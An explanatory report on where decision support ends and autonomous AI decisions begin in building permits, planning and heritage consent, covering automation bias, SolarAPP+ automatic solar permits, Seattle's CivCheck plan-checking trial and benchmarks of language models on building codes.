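# Limits on autonomous AI decisions about public safety, structures and heritage

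## What counts as decision support and what counts as an autonomous decision

Public authorities decide whether people may put up a building, change the use of land or alter a historic place. They also run power grids, water systems and roads, or supervise the companies that do. AI systems now do part of this work. They read drawings, check them against building codes, summarise neighbours' objections and adjust equipment. Most authorities that have these systems use them for advice and leave the decision to a named person, but in a few narrow areas software already decides alone.

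That limit depends on the difference between decision support and an autonomous decision. In *decision support*, a system supplies information, a check or a recommendation, and a person makes the decision. In an *autonomous decision*, a system's output takes effect without a person first considering the individual case. *Final approval* is the step at which an authorised person accepts, changes or rejects a system's proposal.

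Official documents often use the same term for decision support and autonomous decisions. The UK Government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making*, guidance for civil servants, uses "automated decision-making" for both. In its example of a "solely automated" decision, a worker's pay for each shift follows directly from productivity data. In its "assisted" example, a manager issues a warning about lateness after a clock-in system has flagged it. The Chartered Institute of Building adopted the same broad definition in its 2024 guide to AI, according to *Automated decision-making*, an entry in the online construction reference Designing Buildings. So if a council announces automated decision-making in its planning department, an officer may or may not look at the applications.

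### The decisions and who makes them

A building permit confirms that a proposed structure meets the building code, the local law on matters such as fire safety, stairs and loads. In the United States, the decision belongs to the building official, the public officer with legal authority to interpret and enforce that code. One typical municipal code, *Duties and Powers of Building Official*, directs the official to receive applications, review construction documents and issue permits. The International Code Council, which publishes the model codes that most American jurisdictions adopt, says in *IBC Sections 104 and 1703 and the Authority of the Code Official* that code officials "alone have the authority to apply and interpret the code" in their area. Plan review is the check of drawings against building and zoning codes before a permit is issued. In a larger department, staff examine the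 drawings and the official may never see them, but the official's name still goes on every approval, as *The Building Official and the Weight of Responsibility*, a post on a forum for code officials, points out.

Planning permission is a separate decision about whether a development is acceptable in that place at all. In England the local planning authority, usually the council, makes this decision. Its professional officers handled about 96% of applications before a recent reform, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Streamlining the planning system*. Since 31 October 2026 the UK Government's *Town and Country Planning (Discharge of Local Planning Authority Functions) (England) Regulations* (2026) have required an officer, rather than a committee of elected councillors, to decide house extensions and small housing schemes. In a note to the UK Parliament's *Sixth Report* (2026), the housing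 ministry described these as "the more routine applications".

Heritage consent is permission to alter or demolish a place that the law protects for its heritage significance. Heritage significance is a place's value to present and future generations because of its history, architecture, archaeology or meaning to a community. In England, either an officer or a committee may decide whether to grant consent for listed buildings, which are those on the national register. A case goes to the committee only if a senior officer and a senior councillor agree that it raises significant issues. In many American cities, an appointed preservation commission decides.

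Structural design approval usually involves a licensed engineer, who takes responsibility for the calculations and drawings, and a reviewer for the authority, who checks them before the permit is issued. Control room operators, who switch power lines, set pumps and change traffic signals, often have no application to read and sometimes have only seconds to act. A rule that a person must consider each case first may therefore be impossible to follow on a power grid, even though it is easy to write for a house extension.

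### One house extension in four stages

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that people and machines can share into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, so a system may gather all the information but leave the decision entirely to a person.

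Suppose a homeowner applies to add a single-storey extension, four metres deep, to the back of a terraced house. With AI as adviser, the software first gathers information by reading the form, taking dimensions from the drawings, checking whether the house is in a conservation area or a flood zone, and collecting the neighbours' letters. In the analysis stage, it compares the four metres with the council's guideline of three, estimates how much the new wall would shade the kitchen next door, and groups the objections by subject. At the selection stage, it proposes approval on condition that the bricks match. A planning officer sees from the drawings that the shaded window is the only one in the neighbour's kitchen, and refuses the application. The software then carries out the decision by drafting and sending the refusal notice and updating the public register.

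An AI that makes the decision can use exactly the same code for gathering and analysis as one that supports a human decision. The difference comes at selection, where the AI's approval is the decision rather than a proposal. The software sends the notice without anyone at the council having opened the file.

The amount of automation is therefore a poor guide to whether a decision is autonomous. In the first version, software worked at every stage, including the last, and the officer still made the decision. Conversely, if a tool that only gathers information misreads four metres as three, and the officer does not measure for herself, the extension may be approved because of that error even though a person chose the outcome.

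### Why the boundary is hard to fix

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also set out a ten-step scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. At the fifth step, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that these two steps differ in kind and that the scale does not mark this difference. They call required approval a "gate", because nothing happens without the person, and a veto window a "switch", because the process runs by default and the person can only interrupt it.

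Decision support and autonomous decisions may look alike on an ordinary day. One council holds every approval for a building extension until an officer confirms it, while another sends each approval after five working days unless an officer objects. If the officer is ill for a fortnight, the first council sends no approvals, but the second keeps sending them without review. An approval sent before anyone has opened the file is an autonomous decision, even if an officer formally had the power to object.

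The weakness of an approval gate is that a person can approve a recommendation without examining it. An officer who receives 120 recommendations in an eight-hour day has an average of four minutes for each, including any site visits or phone calls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the person may also lack the context or skills to judge the case, or may follow the computer's recommendation to avoid some of the blame.

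An unread approval is a gate in its causal structure, but it counts as an autonomous decision under the definition above because no person considered the case. Legal tests draw the line differently. Baum and Laux accept that the person who clicks is "in the loop", but deny that clicking without judgement amounts to oversight. Privacy International's *We may challenge consequential decisions* sets a stricter test, under which human intervention is meaningful only if the person can critically assess how the system reached its recommendation and has the authority to reject it. Tests of this kind are hard to apply in practice because a log records that an officer clicked at 10:42, but not whether she thought about the decision. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the use of a "human in the loop" as reassurance by people who have not examined what that human's oversight consists of.

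However, people were signing for work they had not personally examined long before AI. The building official described earlier does it every day, and nobody would call those permits autonomous decisions, because a plans examiner on the staff has studied the drawings. If software replaces the examiner and the official still signs, the paperwork looks the same, but no person has considered the case.

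Tools that sort cases for human review are also hard to classify. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that assigned visa applicants to one of three risk levels, based partly on nationality, and officers scrutinised those with higher scores more closely. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) reports that applications from certain nationalities were nonetheless more likely to be refused and took longer. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

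The same problem can arise in planning. A council could use software to sort applications for extensions into a fast lane and a full-review lane, with an officer making every decision in both, but a bad scheme in the fast lane would get only a brief look. In England, a tool that advised on which listed-building cases raise significant issues could in practice determine whether elected councillors ever saw them. A person would still decide each case, but the system would have helped determine how much attention that person gave it. The system would not have made an autonomous decision on the application, but it might well have made one on the routing if nobody checked which lane the case had entered.

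Some systems decide some cases and refer the rest to a person. Palmiotto reports that Norway's immigration directorate automated the processing of family residence and citizenship applications so that only approvals are fully automatic and a caseworker assesses the rest. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identify this kind of selective automation as one of the complications in multi-stage processes. "Autonomous" therefore describes a particular decision better than it describes a product, since the same permit software may decide a simple application and only advise on a complex one.

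### Automation bias

Even an officer who has time to look, and does, may rely too heavily on the machine's output, a tendency called *automation bias*. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that this bias leads to two kinds of error when the machine's advice is imperfect.

Errors of commission come from following wrong advice. For example, a plan-checking tool reads the wrong dimension line and marks a staircase as wide enough, and the reviewer approves it even though the correct width is on the drawing in front of her. Errors of omission come from missing a problem that the tool did not flag. For example, the tool lists six faults in a set of house plans but not the lack of a fire-resistant door between the garage and the living space. The reviewer has the applicant correct all six, then issues the permit without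 noticing that the door is missing.

The omission is probably the harder of the two for a reviewer to guard against, since there is no statement on the screen to disagree with. To find the missing door she has to search the drawings herself, and much of the reason for buying the tool was to spare her that search. Baum and Laux ask whether the person in any such pairing could in principle have formed the same judgement independently. A plan reviewer could, because the full drawings are in the file. Whether she does so in practice has to be measured, and experimenters have tried to estimate the rates of both kinds of error.

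### Written rules, learned patterns and discretion

*Rule-based software* applies conditions that people wrote in advance, while a learned system takes its patterns from data. One example of a learned system is the large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text and which can read documents and write answers or assessments. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides AI systems further into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic types, because these differ in how far citizens and auditors can inspect or contest what they do. In a sample of highly cited papers on AI in government, 31% justified their work by referring to one type of system but studied another.

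With rule-based software, an official can in principle trace a refusal to the line of code that produced it. But Rystrøm and colleagues note that thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow, and that even a readable rule may treat people unfairly when applied to real records. Their example is a rule that denies a benefit after six months without work, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

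Decisions also differ in how much judgment they require. The model American code for houses limits the rise of a stair to 7¾ inches, and anyone with the dimensions can apply that rule and get the same answer. Other provisions need interpretation. The International Code Council explains in a guide to its code for existing buildings that some of the language is "written to be vague" so that the building official can determine what compliance requires. Under the code text in Barrington, New Hampshire's *Code Official Duties & Power*, the official may interpret such wording but may not waive a requirement by doing so. A separate clause covers modifications where practical difficulties arise.

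*Discretion* goes further than interpretation. It is the legal freedom to choose between lawful outcomes by weighing the facts of the case. Two planning officers could disagree about the four-metre extension, one giving more weight to the neighbour's daylight and the other to a growing family's need for space, and both decisions could be lawful. Where officers decide applications, the UK Government's 2026 regulations bar councils from making arrangements that limit the officer's discretion over how to determine them. This appears to rule out a standing instruction to follow whatever the software recommends.

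Either type of software can advise on or take either type of decision, but some pairings work better than others. Fixed rules suit the stair. For the extension, a large language model can write a reasoned paragraph about daylight and family need, but how well it reads doesn't determine whether an authority should act on it without an officer's judgement. Rule-based software can handle the extension only if somebody has already decided how to weigh the considerations. Rystrøm and colleagues describe this as a shift in which officials' case-by-case discretion becomes part of the code. A council that programs its three-metre guideline as a firm limit uses its discretion only once, when it writes the rule. Every homeowner who exceeds the limit then gets the same refusal, whether the extension would face a neighbour's blank wall or darken the neighbour's only kitchen window.

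## Automatic permits for rooftop solar panels

Applying one fixed rule to every house does less harm when the projects are nearly alike, and solar panels on the roofs of ordinary homes come close to that. SolarAPP+ lets software approve the building permit for such panels without any staff member opening the application, so the permit is an autonomous decision about building safety. The California State Association of Counties' *Solar App Webinar Questions* (2023) answers an official who asked what the system does in plan review: "there is no human review". By the end of 2024, 215 American cities, counties and other permitting authorities had fully adopted the system, according to *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026).

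The US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed SolarAPP+ with building officials, code-writing bodies and the solar industry, and launched it in July 2021. The non-profit SolarAPP Foundation now runs it. The foundation's board, as listed in *About SolarAPP+*, includes people from the International Code Council, two city governments, and Tesla and Sunrun, which sell solar systems to homeowners.

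### From application to inspection

Suppose a contractor wants to put six kilowatts of panels, the median size for SolarAPP+ projects, on a detached house. The contractor first compares the project with a published checklist. The one-page checklist in the City of Covina's *SolarAPP PV Eligibility* (2025) covers flat panels on existing one- and two-family houses and townhouses of up to three storeys. The panels and their fixings may weigh no more than four pounds per square foot, and the job may not alter the structure of the house. A house with wooden roof shingles needs ordinary plan review.

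The contractor then answers a standard set of questions about the site, the wiring and the equipment, including the inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into the alternating current a house uses. The SolarAPP Foundation's *How is compliance checked by the portal during the permitting process?* explains that the software looks up the components in the California Energy Commission's equipment lists and calculates whether the design meets the code. One rule limits a string (a row of panels wired end to end) to 600 volts. If each panel can reach 42 volts on the coldest morning, a string of fourteen passes at 588 volts, but adding a fifteenth would raise it to 630 volts and the design would fail.

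The software flags a fault immediately, so the contractor can shorten the string and try again. Once the whole design passes and the contractor has paid, SolarAPP+ issues the permit directly in some places. In others, the contractor uploads the SolarAPP+ approval to the city's permit website, which issues the permit at once. The contractor also receives a checklist for the inspector. Before anyone switches the system on, an inspector checks on site that it matches the approved design, according to the International Code Council's *Contribute to the SolarAPP and help streamline residential solar permitting processes*.

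SolarAPP+ is rule-based software, not machine learning. Its result depends on what the contractor enters, and unlike AI tools that review full building plans, it does not interpret drawings.

### What NREL's reviews found

NREL first compared SolarAPP+ projects with ordinary ones during a pilot in five communities, and *SolarAPP+ Pilot Analysis* found similar inspection pass rates for both. Cook, Akar and colleagues (2024) had much more data for *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)*, because contractors submitted 18,906 projects through the system in 2023. They also asked 47 permitting authorities for data on their ordinary permits. Of these, 32 sent usable records and 12 could supply inspection results.

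The comparison does not adjust for differences between the two groups. Cook and colleagues warn that contractors who use SolarAPP+ may already have been more efficient. The eligibility checklist probably adds another difference, because under it projects with awkward roofs or unusual designs go to ordinary review.

Even so, SolarAPP+ permits were clearly faster. The median ordinary permit for panels without a battery took seven working days to issue, and the median SolarAPP+ permit took none. About 13% of ordinary permits took more than 30 working days, against fewer than 1% of SolarAPP+ permits. The median time from application to passed inspection was 47.5 working days for ordinary permits and 33 for SolarAPP+ permits. The estimate of staff time saved, between 9,080 and 21,790 hours for the year, is rougher because it is based on an assumed 25 to 60 minutes per manual review.

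The inspection results are less clear. Across 11 authorities, about 35% of SolarAPP+ projects without batteries failed at least one inspection, compared with 29% of ordinary projects. Without Phoenix, the rates were 23% for SolarAPP+ and 26% for ordinary permits. Cook and colleagues conclude that fast permits do not cause problems at inspection, and most of the local figures fit that conclusion. But Phoenix issued the most SolarAPP+ permits, so a weakness in automatic approval would have had the most chances to appear there.

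Failure rates test the software only indirectly. Of the failures with a known reason, 78% involved poor workmanship, which a plan reviewer could not have found in the drawings. Another 17% occurred because the installation did not match the SolarAPP+ plan or the checklist was missing from the site. Neither figure includes unsafe designs that the software approved.

Contractors submitted 37,393 projects in 2024, and 73% included a battery, up from 26% in 2023. The 2023 inspection data included only 156 SolarAPP+ inspections of battery projects, so the better evidence is about projects without batteries, which made up only 27% of submissions in 2024.

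### California's mandate and what it leaves out

More than 70 authorities adopted SolarAPP+ in the last months of 2023, largely because California had made automatic solar permits compulsory. The law, SB 379, requires cities and counties to have SolarAPP+ or an equivalent online platform that checks code compliance and lets licensed contractors get permits in real time. According to the text on FindLaw, places with more than 50,000 people had until 30 September 2023 to comply, and smaller cities had another year. Cities with fewer than 5,000 people are exempt, as are counties with fewer than 150,000 and every city inside them.

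According to the California Assembly Committee on Local Government's *SB 379* (2022), the bill's author argued that permit delays led at least 10% of applicants to withdraw. The one registered opponent, the California Contract Cities Association, complained of lost local control and too little help with the change, but did not argue that automatic permits were unsafe.

A 2004 law had already taken away most of officials' discretion over these permits. It required them to approve solar installations without a discretionary review unless they had good cause to expect harm to public health or safety. In most cases, SB 379 therefore automated a check whose outcome the rules already determined, which makes it a weak precedent for decisions in which an officer has to weigh competing interests.

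The mandate covers solar systems up to 38.4 kilowatts, and batteries only when they accompany solar panels. Cities may also use ordinary review for any project that SolarAPP+ cannot process. The SolarAPP Foundation's *What types of systems are eligible for SolarAPP+ review?* excludes ground-mounted, ballasted, commercial and utility-scale systems, as well as systems on multi-family buildings. The Covina checklist also excludes carports and mobile homes. Because SB 379 refers to the most recent version of SolarAPP+, cities' duty appears to expand whenever the software's scope does, up to the limits in the statute.

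SB 379 has no separate exemption for historic buildings, and SolarAPP+ does not judge whether panels would spoil the view of a protected house from the street. The SolarAPP Foundation's *How are historic districts or special zoning requirements addressed in SolarAPP+?* explains that a city can supply a map of its protected areas and choose between two settings. "Block" sends the project to ordinary review. "Record" notifies the contractor of the local requirements and lets the application continue, so the protection depends on the contractor acting on the notice. A city that has not supplied a map has to tell contractors about its rules some other way.

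In Richmond, California, the city's *SolarAPP+ For Solar Installers* requires the owner of a property on the local historic register to obtain a certificate from the planning division before the contractor applies for the automatic permit. Planners grant the certificate only if the panels are consistent with federal standards for rehabilitating historic buildings. In Tucson, where contractors also use SolarAPP+, the city required an advisory board to review panels on a house in a historic zone and asked for drawings of their placement. Both steps would still be needed if the electrical calculations were more accurate, because the planners and the board are judging how much visible change is acceptable in a historic place.

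### Symbium and Virginia's platform

Bakersfield, California, issues instant approvals through a private platform, Symbium. It covers a wider range of projects than SolarAPP+, including electric vehicle chargers, reroofing, heating and air conditioning, according to KERO's *No lines, no paperwork Bakersfield permits go digital*. The City of Pinole's *Instant Permitting for Residential Energy Projects* describes the process in another Californian city: the applicant answers questions about the project, the software compares the answers with state and local rules, and qualifying projects get a permit automatically. Symbium (2023) says its technology turns laws and regulations into workflows, which suggests it too is rule-based.

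Virginia passed a law in 2026 for a state platform that will review plans and issue solar permits instantly. Under the Code of Virginia's *Smart Solar Permitting Platform; residential solar energy systems*, local governments must accept applications through it or an equivalent by 1 July 2028. The statute requires the platform to handle systems of up to four pounds per square foot on a permitted roof, with a main electrical disconnect of up to 200 amps. The weight limit is the same one that SolarAPP+ uses as an engineering shortcut.

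### Four conditions and what happens without them

Automatic permits for rooftop solar panels rely on four safeguards, each against a different kind of error: a closed set of rules, standard equipment, a licensed installer who vouches for the work, and an inspection afterwards.

Without the closed set of rules, the software would have to handle cases nobody had planned for. For instance, a homeowner might want panels on a patio cover. The cover's safety depends on the posts, the footings and how the builder fixed it to the house, and SolarAPP+ cannot check them. At present such a project goes to a plan reviewer. If the software accepted it anyway, the permit would not be reliable evidence that the cover could carry the panels.

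Closed rules can also be stricter than a site requires. San Bernardino County has at least five snow-load zones, but in 2023 SolarAPP+ could hold only one value for each jurisdiction. The county was advised to enter the heaviest load, so a contractor working where it never snows would have to design for mountain snow or use ordinary review. This errs on the side of safety but means that some installations would use more steel than they need.

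With standard equipment, the software only has to check that the model is on a list, rather than judge whether the product is safe. If a homeowner could enter a home-made battery, the software would have to rely on the owner's figures, and it would still issue a permit if a figure was false but the calculation was correct.

SolarAPP+ relies on the installer's word because the software does not inspect the house. It does not require a site plan, according to the SolarAPP Foundation's *How is the location of the solar system identified to confirm adherence*, but the contractor must attest that all work will comply with the codes. The system also verifies that the contractor's licence is valid. The terms of use make the contractor liable for code compliance and installation, according to the SolarAPP Foundation's *What is the AHJ's liability should something go wrong with an installation* (an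 AHJ is the local permitting authority). If anyone could apply anonymously, applicants would face few consequences for a false answer. Cities keep their usual legal immunities under SB 379.

A contractor who wants the permit may still attest to false answers, so inspection is the most important condition for a city to keep. Between a quarter and a third of the SolarAPP+ projects in the 2023 data failed at least one inspection, depending on whether Phoenix is included, mostly because of bad workmanship. Without inspections, homeowners would have switched on those systems with the problems unfixed.

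### Whether inspection only postpones the human check

A sceptic could reply that the human decision has only moved from the permit review to the site inspection. Nobody may switch the panels on until an inspector has passed them, so a person still controls the step that matters most for safety.

The software can approve a permit without anyone at the city considering whether the design is sound. The contractor may then lawfully drill into the roof and wire the house. An inspector comes later, but only checks whether the work is well made and matches the approved design.

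For rooftop solar, the inspection is arguably more useful than the earlier plan review, because the inspector sees the wiring itself rather than the contractor's description of it. Mistakes are also cheap to correct at that stage. Cook and colleagues assume that fixing the problems after a failed inspection takes eight hours of an installer's or electrician's time and costs about $200. The same argument would not work for a demolition permit, because an inspection afterwards would come too late to save the building.

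Some errors could still get past both stages. In 2023, one official asked whether SolarAPP+ accounts for rafters that already span too far. The official was told that it does not evaluate roof loading at all, because systems under four pounds per square foot would not harm the structure. That is probably right for most roofs, but if a roof is already too weak, the software's questions would not reveal it, and an inspector following a checklist about the solar equipment may not look at the rafters either. A plan reviewer could at least ask for the rafters' dimensions.

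The reply also depends on how much the inspector sees. The City of Sacramento's *Virtual Inspections* states that remote inspection is compulsory for home solar permits from 12 January 2026. The SolarAPP Foundation's *How to Join the SolarAPP Virtual Inspection Pilot (Installer Guide)* describes a pilot in which installers send photographs and videos with location data, and a human inspector approves them, asks for more or rejects them. Because the installer holds the camera, remote inspection lacks some of the independence that makes a site visit valuable.

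A remote inspection is not necessarily worse than a site visit. The former head of Pima County's development services department in Arizona told St. John (*Why smartphone cameras could unlock cheaper, faster rooftop solar*) that she spent more time on a remote inspection than on a site visit, which might last five minutes after a long drive. Placer County in California accepts only live video so that its inspectors know they are looking at the right house. It also occasionally sends someone to audit the work in person.

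## AI checks of building plans in Seattle

A whole house is harder for software to check than a set of rooftop solar panels. Contractors who apply through SolarAPP+ type in the figures, but the dimensions of a house are spread over many drawings, and its design has to satisfy far more rules. From March to October 2025, the City of Seattle tested CivCheck, a commercial AI tool that reads and checks such drawings. CivCheck could not issue or refuse a permit. The city tested it as decision support, mainly for applicants, who would see its findings before submitting their plans.

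The city wanted fewer faulty applications. Between 50% and 70% arrived incomplete or incorrect, according to the City of Seattle's *Modernizing Seattle's Permitting Process*. A typical application for "middle housing", which includes single-family homes, townhouses and small second homes on the same lot, goes through 2.6 rounds of intake screening and then 3.7 rounds of plan review by several teams, according to the city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*. During intake screening, staff check that every document is present and complete. Each round of screening or review takes about a month. Staff would send plans back less often if applicants corrected their mistakes before submitting them.

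### What CivCheck reads and which checks it runs

CivCheck uses several AI techniques to convert PDF plans and forms into structured data, such as the width of a hallway. Fixed rules then test the data. A wrong result can therefore come from a badly written rule or a misread drawing. If the software reads a 32-inch hallway as 42 inches, a correctly written rule for hallway width will still pass the design.

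For the trial, CivCheck ran 34 completeness checks and 67 compliance checks. The completeness checks include whether the application has a geotechnical report, whether the forms are signed and whether the site plan has a north arrow. Of the compliance checks, 20 are for zoning, 14 for fire and smoke protection, 18 for rooms (ceiling heights and safety glass, for example) and 13 for stairs, exits and guard rails. Only two are listed under structure, and they cover design criteria and foundation drainage. No check specifically addresses the size of beams or footings. The city's structural reviewers were more sceptical than their colleagues about whether AI could assess complex engineering.

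### The completeness test and the compliance test

CivCheck's employees loaded the applications, and city staff judged the output. About 40 staff had access to the platform and at least 14 took an active part.

The completeness test used 29 applications that had already passed intake. City reviewers had recorded 90 reasons for sending them back. CivCheck found 48 of these and missed 7 that its checks should have caught. It had no check for the other 35. The reported accuracy of 87% (48 of 55) excludes those 35. When they are included, CivCheck found 53% of the reasons.

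The AI also requested a topographic survey in four cases where staff had not. The city normally requires a survey on such sites, but the intake screener had waived it. One site had steep slopes, but all the work was inside an existing basement, and the geotechnical team confirmed to the screener that the slopes did not matter. The City of Seattle treats the four cases as evidence that intake needs discretion, and they do not count against the 87%.

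The compliance test used 57 applications that were still in plan review. Reviewers did their normal zoning and structural reviews, then opened CivCheck to see whether it had passed or failed each item. They commented on 86 of the 1,262 checks, and the city treated their silence on the rest as agreement. The city also compared CivCheck's results with the reviewers' final decisions, and the two agreed 91.7% of the time. In 6.4% of cases the tool passed something the reviewer wanted corrected, and in 1.9% it failed something the reviewer approved.

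In most of the disagreements, therefore, CivCheck made the less safe error of passing an item that needed correction. If the percentages apply to all 1,262 checks, it passed about 81 such items, or more than one per application. Some may have been minor. The common faults in the sample ranged from houses that covered too much of their lot to missing smoke alarms.

The 92% agreement rate is also a poor measure of how many faults the tool catches. Most items on most plans are fine, so a tool that passed everything would agree with the reviewers most of the time. The city did not report how many of the 1,262 items needed correction. If 200 did, for instance, CivCheck would have missed about 40% of them and still agreed with the reviewers on 92% of all checks.

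### Why Seattle recommended a pilot only for completeness

The city recommended a further pilot with real applicants who volunteer, but only for completeness checks. Accuracy cannot be the reason for excluding compliance checks, since they had the higher reported score. The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, a summary of the trial, explains that coverage matters as much as accuracy. An applicant avoids a round of review only by correcting every fault the reviewers would have found in that round, so if the tool catches nine faults out of ten, the plans still come back for correction.

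It looks possible for software to check every requirement at intake, where the requirements are fewer and simpler. Building codes contain thousands of requirements, and the city does not know how many of them software could check. Plan review also involves about six teams working in parallel, so a faster zoning review does not shorten the overall review if the drainage team is the slowest.

The City of Seattle estimated the effect of the tool on the median time for each stage:

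| Stage | Without CivCheck | With the checks in the trial | With much wider coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake screening | 54.5 days | 29 days | 8 days |
| Plan review | 161 days | 146 days | 117 days |

These are projections, because no applicant used CivCheck to prepare an application during the trial. They assume that applicants would correct every fault the tool found. The intake figure in the last column also assumes that the tool could run every intake check.

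Staff also feared that applicants would take a pass to mean that the design met the whole code, and that reviewers would make errors of omission by looking only at the listed items.

Subjective requirements made both kinds of check harder. While setting up the tool, the city and the company sometimes struggled to define which projects needed which documents. The city concluded that it has more work to do to make its requirements "clearer and less subjective". It added in its full report that there are limits to how far it can simplify codes that protect people's lives.

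Clearer rules would help the software, but applicants did not all want stricter ones. In interviews with 20 builders, architects, homeowners and others, one architect asked for access to a person who could override the tool in unusual cases. A developer feared that perfect enforcement would add paperwork without changing what anyone built. In the basement case, for example, a clear rule that every steep site needs a survey would have made the owner pay to map a slope that nobody was going to touch. The city could add an exception for basements, but somebody has to think of each exception before the software can apply it.

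The recommendation was more modest than the city's earlier hopes. According to GeekWire's *Seattle to deploy AI to speed up housing and small business permit*, the mayor's office said in 2025 that AI could cut housing review cycles by half or more. The office expected a public launch in 2026. In June 2026 the city was still exploring how to fund and support such tools.

### Agreement with reviewers and being right

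Both of Seattle's accuracy figures compare CivCheck with city reviewers, who can be wrong. If the tool and the reviewer both overlook a missing smoke alarm, that counts as agreement. If the tool finds a narrow stair that the reviewer approved by mistake, that counts as an error by the tool. The completeness test has the same problem, because its 90 faults include only those that reviewers recorded.

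CivCheck also adjusted its checks during the trial to match the reviewers' interpretations, and agreement improved. Matching the reviewers is arguably the right aim for a vague clause, since applicants have to meet the city's interpretation. But the width of a stair can be read from the drawing, so that check should match the drawing even if the reviewer disagrees.

Reviewers in the compliance test finished their own review before they saw the tool's results, which strengthened the test because the output was less likely to sway them. In everyday use a reviewer might well see the results first, and experiments have studied people's tendency to over-rely on such output. A stronger test of correctness would use plans in which the testers had planted faults.

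### Two illustrative calculations

The two calculations below use invented figures and are not findings about CivCheck. They show why 92% can be a good score for one check but a poor basis for issuing a permit without review.

If a plan needs 50 checks, each 92% reliable, and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 results are right is 0.92^50, or about 1.5%. The average plan would have four wrong results. Real errors are probably not independent, since one blurred drawing may cause errors in ten checks on the same plan without affecting other plans. More than 1.5% of plans would then have entirely correct results, but the average would still be four errors per plan.

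Suppose 20 plans out of 1,000 have a serious fault, and a tool catches 92% of the faulty plans and wrongly flags 8% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with a serious fault | 18.4 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Sound plans | 78.4 | 901.6 | 980 |
| All plans | 96.8 | 903.2 | 1,000 |

Only 18.4 of the 96.8 flags, or about 19%, point to a serious fault, so a reviewer who investigates them will usually find nothing seriously wrong and may start to take flags less seriously. One or two faulty plans also pass without a flag.

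The same table gives a good reason to use the tool. Of all the plans, one in 50 had a serious fault, compared with about one in 560 of those the tool did not flag. A city with few reviewers could sensibly have them spend most of their time on the 97 flagged plans. Whether it should issue the other 903 permits without any review, as cities do for rooftop solar panels, depends on how many of the remaining faults a person would have found and how much harm those faults could do.

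### How language models perform on building codes

In CivCheck, fixed rules decide whether an item passes. Researchers have also tested large language models that interpret the code themselves.

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, asked several models how much lighting power an American energy standard allows for a bank with 500 square metres of floor space. The correct answer was 3,019 watts. Even when they could search the standard, the models gave answers of 5,400, 5,500 and 7,585 watts as well as the correct one. The errors arose mainly because the standard has more than one table of lighting values, and some models used a table meant for rating a building's overall performance.

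The researchers then had a language model turn the question into a floor area, a building type and an edition of the standard, and pass these to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's rule-based compliance software. This gave 3,019 watts every time. One question about lighting is a small test, and COMcheck can only check the rules that its developers have written into it. But the result supports CivCheck's approach of using AI to read the documents and fixed rules to judge them.

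Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created a larger test on fire safety rules in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*. They wrote 400 multiple-choice and 100 open-ended questions on Hong Kong's fire code with help from local architects and a fire engineer. One of the open-ended questions is whether a restaurant for 80 people may have a main exit door that swings inwards. It may not, because a door that serves more than 30 people has to open in the direction of escape.

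The commercial models got about 80–90% of the multiple-choice questions right. On the open questions, experts rated five models' answers for accuracy, and the models' average scores ranged from 57 to 66 out of 100. The experts rated the same answers higher for clarity, so a wrong answer could still sound professional. However, the prompts named the code without including its text, which makes the test harder than reviewing a plan with the code open.

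*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 196 tasks using real construction documents, many with faults the researchers had planted. Most of the researchers work for Nomic, which makes some of the tools in the test. The best score was 98 out of 100 for finding mismatches between a drawing set's index and its sheet titles, but 23 for checking whether a contractor's submitted products and documents met the drawings and specifications. The agents also reported many problems that did not exist.

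In one task, the agents had to spot a label that wrongly described the part of the drawing it pointed to. They scored 100% when the text alone revealed the mistake, but 5% when they had to follow the line from the label to the part. A tool with that weakness could read all the text on a plan correctly and still assign a fire rating to the wrong wall.

*MMArch* (Du, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between AI and people. It used 1,212 questions about figures from architecture and engineering papers, such as load curves and heat-flow diagrams. The best model answered 52% correctly, and a panel of architects and engineers answered 95%. The gap would be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions, because the researchers had discarded any question that a test model could usually answer. The models failed mostly at combining evidence and applying engineering principles, not at finding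 the evidence.

These studies support human review of work that depends on reading drawings or weighing requirements against each other. Better models could remove this reason for human review, and the newest models would probably already score higher than those tested.

### The building official's power to interpret the code and accept alternatives

The main argument for human judgement in code work starts from the building official's legal power to interpret the code. The official cannot use that power to waive the code's requirements, and the International Code Council's *2024 International Building Code* (2023) also requires interpretations to fit the code's intent and purpose.

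She may also accept materials and methods that the code does not mention. According to Thomas's *2024 IBC Update*, a course for code officials, an alternative must meet the intent of the code and be at least equal to what the code prescribes in quality, strength, effectiveness, durability and safety, including fire safety.

Suppose a manufacturer proposes a new wall panel of recycled plastic for a three-storey block of flats. It sends the official the results of a fire test on a sample one metre wide. She has to decide whether a test of that size predicts how the finished wall would burn, and whether the laboratory is acceptable. She may require a report from an engineer or an independent peer review. If she rejects the panel, she must explain why in writing.

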